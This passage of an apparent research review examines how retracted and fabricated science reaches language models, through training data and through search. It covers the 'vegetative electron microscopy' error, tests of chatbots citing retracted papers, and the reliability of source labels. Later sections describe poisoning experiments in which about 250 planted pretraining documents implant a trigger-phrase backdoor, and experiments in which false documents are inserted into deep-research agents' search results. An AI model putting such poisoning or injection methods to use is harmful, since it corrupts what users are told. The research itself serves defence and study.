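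Labels work better in the prompt. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swapped "high" and "low" reliability labels on evidence that models used to check facts. The models' confidence and their decisions about whether to search further followed the labels in 49 of 50 comparisons. But models still don't discount bad sources enough. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models shifted towards a suggested answer even when the prompt described the source as right 0% of the time, and *The SMeL Test* (2025) also found that models have trouble with untrustworthy sources. A system that looks up papers while answering could use such labels, but they don't correct claims the model has already learned.

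### Labelling or removing

Removing papers that are known to be bad looks better on current evidence. Retracted papers make up so little of peS2o that a builder loses almost nothing by dropping them, and the notices in these experiments didn't stop models from believing plausible claims. The main drawback is that the model may never learn that a famous paper was withdrawn. A builder can fix that by adding documents that explain what happened and what later studies found. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) examines another option, trying to remove a claim after training.

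The trade-off is different for journals that are merely suspect. Keeping only papers from the top journals discards most sound papers, while tagging every paper with its journal's name or ISSN keeps them all and may make training more efficient. The tag could also help the model learn each journal's track record, if the rest of the corpus reflects it.

That condition may be hard to meet. Krasheninnikov's model saw five training questions about every person in stage one, so it immediately had evidence against the false definitions. Most scientific papers never get a published replication, and the corpus may contain nothing that contradicts a fabricated result on an obscure gene. A builder could supply some of the missing evidence by adding replication results, corrections and critical comments from PubPeer, with the journal's tag on each. I expect this would help most for journals with many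 such documents, which are often the ones already known to have problems.

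## False and retracted science in what models say

The source-mark experiments used invented text, but mistakes from real scientific papers also appear in model output. Researchers have traced one of these mistakes most of the way to its origin.

### Vegetative electron microscopy

"Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory method, but no such method exists. The real one is scanning electron microscopy, which builds up an image of a surface by sweeping a beam of electrons across it. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, attribute the phrase to two unrelated mistakes:

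1. The journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two papers in columns in the 1950s. The software that later digitised them read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.
2. In 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so this was probably a translation error.

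In November 2022 a Russian chemist who posts on PubPeer under a pseudonym noticed the phrase in a Springer Nature journal paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, the paper matched a Farsi advertisement offering places on its author list. Springer Nature retracted it in 2024, citing compromised peer review among other problems. Alexander Magazinov, one of the researchers who coined "tortured phrase", searched for the nonsense phrase and found more papers, most of them with authors from Iran. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22.

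Publishers responded differently to papers containing the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". MDPI corrected one paper to read "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended the phrase in a paper about cellulose made by bacteria, because the journal's editor considered it short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

Magazinov suggested that an AI model might have picked up the phrase from a 1959 scan and passed it on to fraudulent papers. A follow-up on the same page as Retraction Watch's *Seven years after ‘noncompliance’ finding, whistleblowers push for retractions* (2025) raised the Farsi typo as an alternative explanation. The typo explains the 2017 and 2019 papers better, since they came out before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Models could still have helped spread the phrase later.

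To find out when models learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to continue. The earlier models GPT-2 and BERT didn't produce the phrase, but GPT-3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 consistently did. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all used it. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, the team concluded that the phrase most likely reached them through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

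### What the test shows about cause

The test is good evidence that GPT-3 had learned this sequence of words. It is weaker evidence about when the phrase entered the training data, because GPT-3 is also more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more of their training text. GPT-2's training data could have included the phrase without GPT-2 memorising it. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-3's training text, so the case for Common Crawl as the source is an argument by elimination. The test also can't distinguish between the scans, the Iranian papers and web pages that copied either.

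The test also doesn't show that models caused the rise in papers that use the phrase. Authors may have copied it from one another or repeated the same translation error. Evidence that a model wrote a particular sentence would have to come from drafts or chat logs. The test doesn't show that a chatbot would recommend the method to a biologist either, since a model can continue a memorised passage without having internalised its content.

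A venue label would not have kept the phrase out, because *Bacteriological Reviews* was a proper scientific journal and the mistake came from the scanning. A keyword filter would remove the phrase, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that it would also remove the articles that explain why the phrase is nonsense.

### Retracted papers in chatbots' answers

Retracted papers are easier to study than a stray phrase, because a correct answer can mention the retraction. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 one question about the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. The questions took the form "Which study concludes that...?", so using the retracted paper was the expected response, and a more useful measure is how often answers included a warning about the retraction.

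Gu's group had earlier tested ChatGPT on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes that test and reports the magazine's own test of four research tools on questions about the same papers:

| Tool | Retracted papers tested | Answers that used a retracted paper | Answers with a warning | Figures from |
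|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93 | 74 | 46 | Yao and colleagues |
| Grok 3 | 93 | 69 | 32 | Yao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93 | 1 | 0 | Yao and colleagues |
| ChatGPT-4o | 21 | 5 | 3 | MIT Technology Review |
| Elicit | 21 | 5 | 0 | MIT Technology Review |
| Perplexity | 21 | 11 | 0 | MIT Technology Review |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 21 | 17 | 0 | MIT Technology Review |
| Consensus | 21 | 18 | 0 | MIT Technology Review |

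In the larger test, 62% of ChatGPT's answers that used a retracted paper included a warning, compared with 46% of Grok's. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but 82 of its 93 answers contained an invented reference instead. None of the three models wrongly labeled any of 20 sound papers as retracted.

Other studies also found that tools made for research did worst. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. The research tools SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus did so for none. When asked for an overview of a topic, the tools included the retracted paper without a warning in two to eight of the 15 cases, depending on the tool. The sample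 is too small to rank the tools with much confidence, and the results are from mid-2025.

Konradin Metze's team gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers by Joachim Boldt, a researcher with a very large number of retractions, and by other people named J. Boldt. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that the chatbots recognised fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the other authors' papers. The chatbots apparently relied partly on the author's name, much as choosing papers by venue label relies on the journal.

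### Errors from training and errors from search

A chatbot can repeat a retracted finding because it learned the finding in training or because it found the paper in a web search while answering. Choosing better training text can fix only the first kind of error.

The three open models that missed most of the well-known retracted papers in the Thelwall study had no web access, so their answers came from their training. All three recognised the same 14 papers as retracted, whereas independent guesses would have produced agreement on about 0.5. The models had therefore learned something about those retractions, probably from overlapping training text, but the reasons they gave were often wrong. One model attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to concerns about fabricated data, but the journal's notice concerned the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

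When the models answered that a paper had not been retracted, they often gave as a reason that its title and abstract didn't mention a retraction. They may have been checking the text they were given rather than recalling what they had learned. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* gives an example in which OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute trained on its Dolma 3 corpus, answered confidently without accounting for a later correction.

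The clearest evidence that search can introduce errors comes from Consensus. The company added retraction data to its search engine, and when MIT Technology Review repeated its test two months later, the number of retracted papers cited fell from 18 to five. Elicit removes papers that the OpenAlex catalogue marks as retracted. These fixes are limited because publishers mark retractions differently and copies of papers on other websites may carry no notice. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, doesn't call even its database comprehensive. A search tool can still update its retraction list every day, but the text a model was trained on doesn't change.

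Most studies can't show whether a chatbot's false claims came from its training text or from a search. Labenbacher and colleagues acknowledge this, though five of the 15 papers they used had been retracted only weeks before the tests began. The training text of most of the tools probably predates those retractions, so a correct answer would have needed a search. The same uncertainty applies to "bixonimania", a disease that a Swedish team invented to see how false information gets into chatbots. Smithsonian magazine reports that the team posted two blog articles and two unreviewed research reports about it in early 2024, and that chatbots later described it as real.

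### Claims in academic and clinical form

The bixonimania team wrote two of its four documents as research papers. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether that form makes a false claim more convincing to a model. They studied "deep research" agents, programs that run many searches and then write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they made up a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it in four styles, attributed to institutions of high, medium or low authority. They then inserted these documents into the agents' search results.

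None of the reports reached the false conclusion without a false document, but an average of 54.7% did with one. The next table gives the percentage of reports that adopted the false conclusion, usually with three documents inserted. The rows that compare styles use high-authority institutions, and the rows that compare levels of authority use the paper style.

| False document | Open-source agents, average of six set-ups | Gemini Deep Research |
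|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |
| High-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |

Papers were the most persuasive style and posts the least persuasive in all six open-source set-ups. This effect may not come from format alone, since papers have room for methods and results and so may have appeared to offer more evidence. The experiment used only false documents, so it doesn't show whether paying more attention to papers would help an agent when the papers are sound.

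The agents had the means to detect the false documents. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had each identified as false, and three of those models also powered the agents. Telling the agents to verify what they found lowered the adoption rate from 60–76% to 37–57%. *DRNOISE* (2026) similarly found that one plausible document was often enough to mislead agents on tasks they had previously got right.

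Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports on a *Lancet Digital Health* study in which 20 models accepted mistakes in realistic hospital discharge notes more often than mistakes in social media conversations. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* gives the rate as almost 47% for discharge notes and about 32% overall. The clinical form may not explain the whole gap, because discharge notes and social media probably also contain different kinds of mistakes.

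When two sources conflict, both the source of a claim and how often the claim appears affect which one models favour. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, each attributed to a made-up source. Most models favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Giving a person an academic title made little difference.

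The models usually followed a table from the government over one from a social media user, but they tended to do the opposite when the user's table appeared twice. When a single table named two social media users, the models mostly stayed with the government's, so repeating the text mattered more than the number of people behind it. Extra training reduced this bias in a small model by up to 79.2%. The experiment didn't include journals, and the models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, but the result is worrying for topics where many paper-mill articles make similar claims.

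All of these experiments showed the model the false claim while it was answering. Slocum and colleagues found that when a model instead learned a claim in training, credible names had no effect on how strongly the model believed it. Academic form may therefore matter more for search tools than for choosing pretraining text.

### The argument from dilution

A builder could accept all of this and still argue that bad papers are too small a share of a corpus to matter. Known retractions are a tiny fraction of peS2o, and sound papers are far more common than fabricated ones even by the higher estimates of fabrication. The exam questions that Mohri and colleagues used also suggest that, on well-covered subjects, better sources would contradict many of the false claims.

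Most fabricated papers probably have little effect on what a model answers. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. A typical fabricated paper is a single document that few people cite, because its buyers need a publication more than they need readers.

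However, the averages hide large differences between topics. Paper mills favour a few subfields, and on gastric cancer there may be only three or four sound papers for each fabricated one. If a fabricated paper is about one gene in one cancer, there may be no sound papers on the same subject.

Contradiction also depends on somebody publishing the contrary result. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, defines a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or hold up when somebody repeats the study. For psychology, Chauhan's rough estimate is

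$$0.92 - 0.36 = 0.56,$$

where 0.36 comes from an attempt to replicate 100 studies. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong, so the true gap may be smaller. But if journals rarely print negative results, sound papers dilute a false claim without contradicting it. Chauhan's example is "ego depletion", the idea that self-control runs down with use. A model that saw only the early papers would find a coherent body of support, although a large replication across many laboratories later found little evidence for the effect.

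The microscopy phrase is a small test of dilution. "Scanning electron microscopy" must be far more common than the nonsense version in any large corpus, yet GPT-3 produced the nonsense version because its prompt contained wording that few other documents shared. Common text determines what a model writes by default, but a specific enough prompt can elicit text from a rare document. Questions about obscure genes are often that specific.

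### Planted documents and ordinary bad papers

A larger pretraining corpus did not protect models from planted documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included a few documents designed to make them write gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. In related tests, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

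The dilution argument assumes that the share of bad text determines the harm, but in these experiments the number of bad documents did. If the same were true of fabricated papers, adding more web text to a corpus wouldn't reduce their effect. But ordinary bad papers differ from planted documents in several ways:

- All the planted documents taught the same response, whereas fabricated papers make thousands of separate claims. Few of those claims would appear in as many as 250 documents.
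- The trigger occurred only in the planted documents, so nothing in the clean text taught a different response to it. A claim about a gene competes with whatever else the corpus contains about that gene.
- Producing gibberish after a trigger is a simple habit, whereas a model has to internalize a false finding.
- Someone who plants documents is trying to change a model. Paper mills are trying to satisfy editors.

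The experiments are therefore weak evidence about the average fabricated paper. They are more relevant to a template that a paper mill reuses, or to a famous fraudulent study that hundreds of later papers cite as true, because both put the same claim into many documents.

False text can also do harm without a trigger. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found that training models on false documents affected both their direct answers and the decisions that depended on those answers. Training on truthful corrections restored the right answers but not the decisions. Some models that answered correctly when asked directly still leaned towards the false answer when making a decision. Adding replications and corrections to a corpus may therefore repair a model's answers about a bad paper without removing all of the paper's influence, which is another reason to remove known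 bad papers before training.
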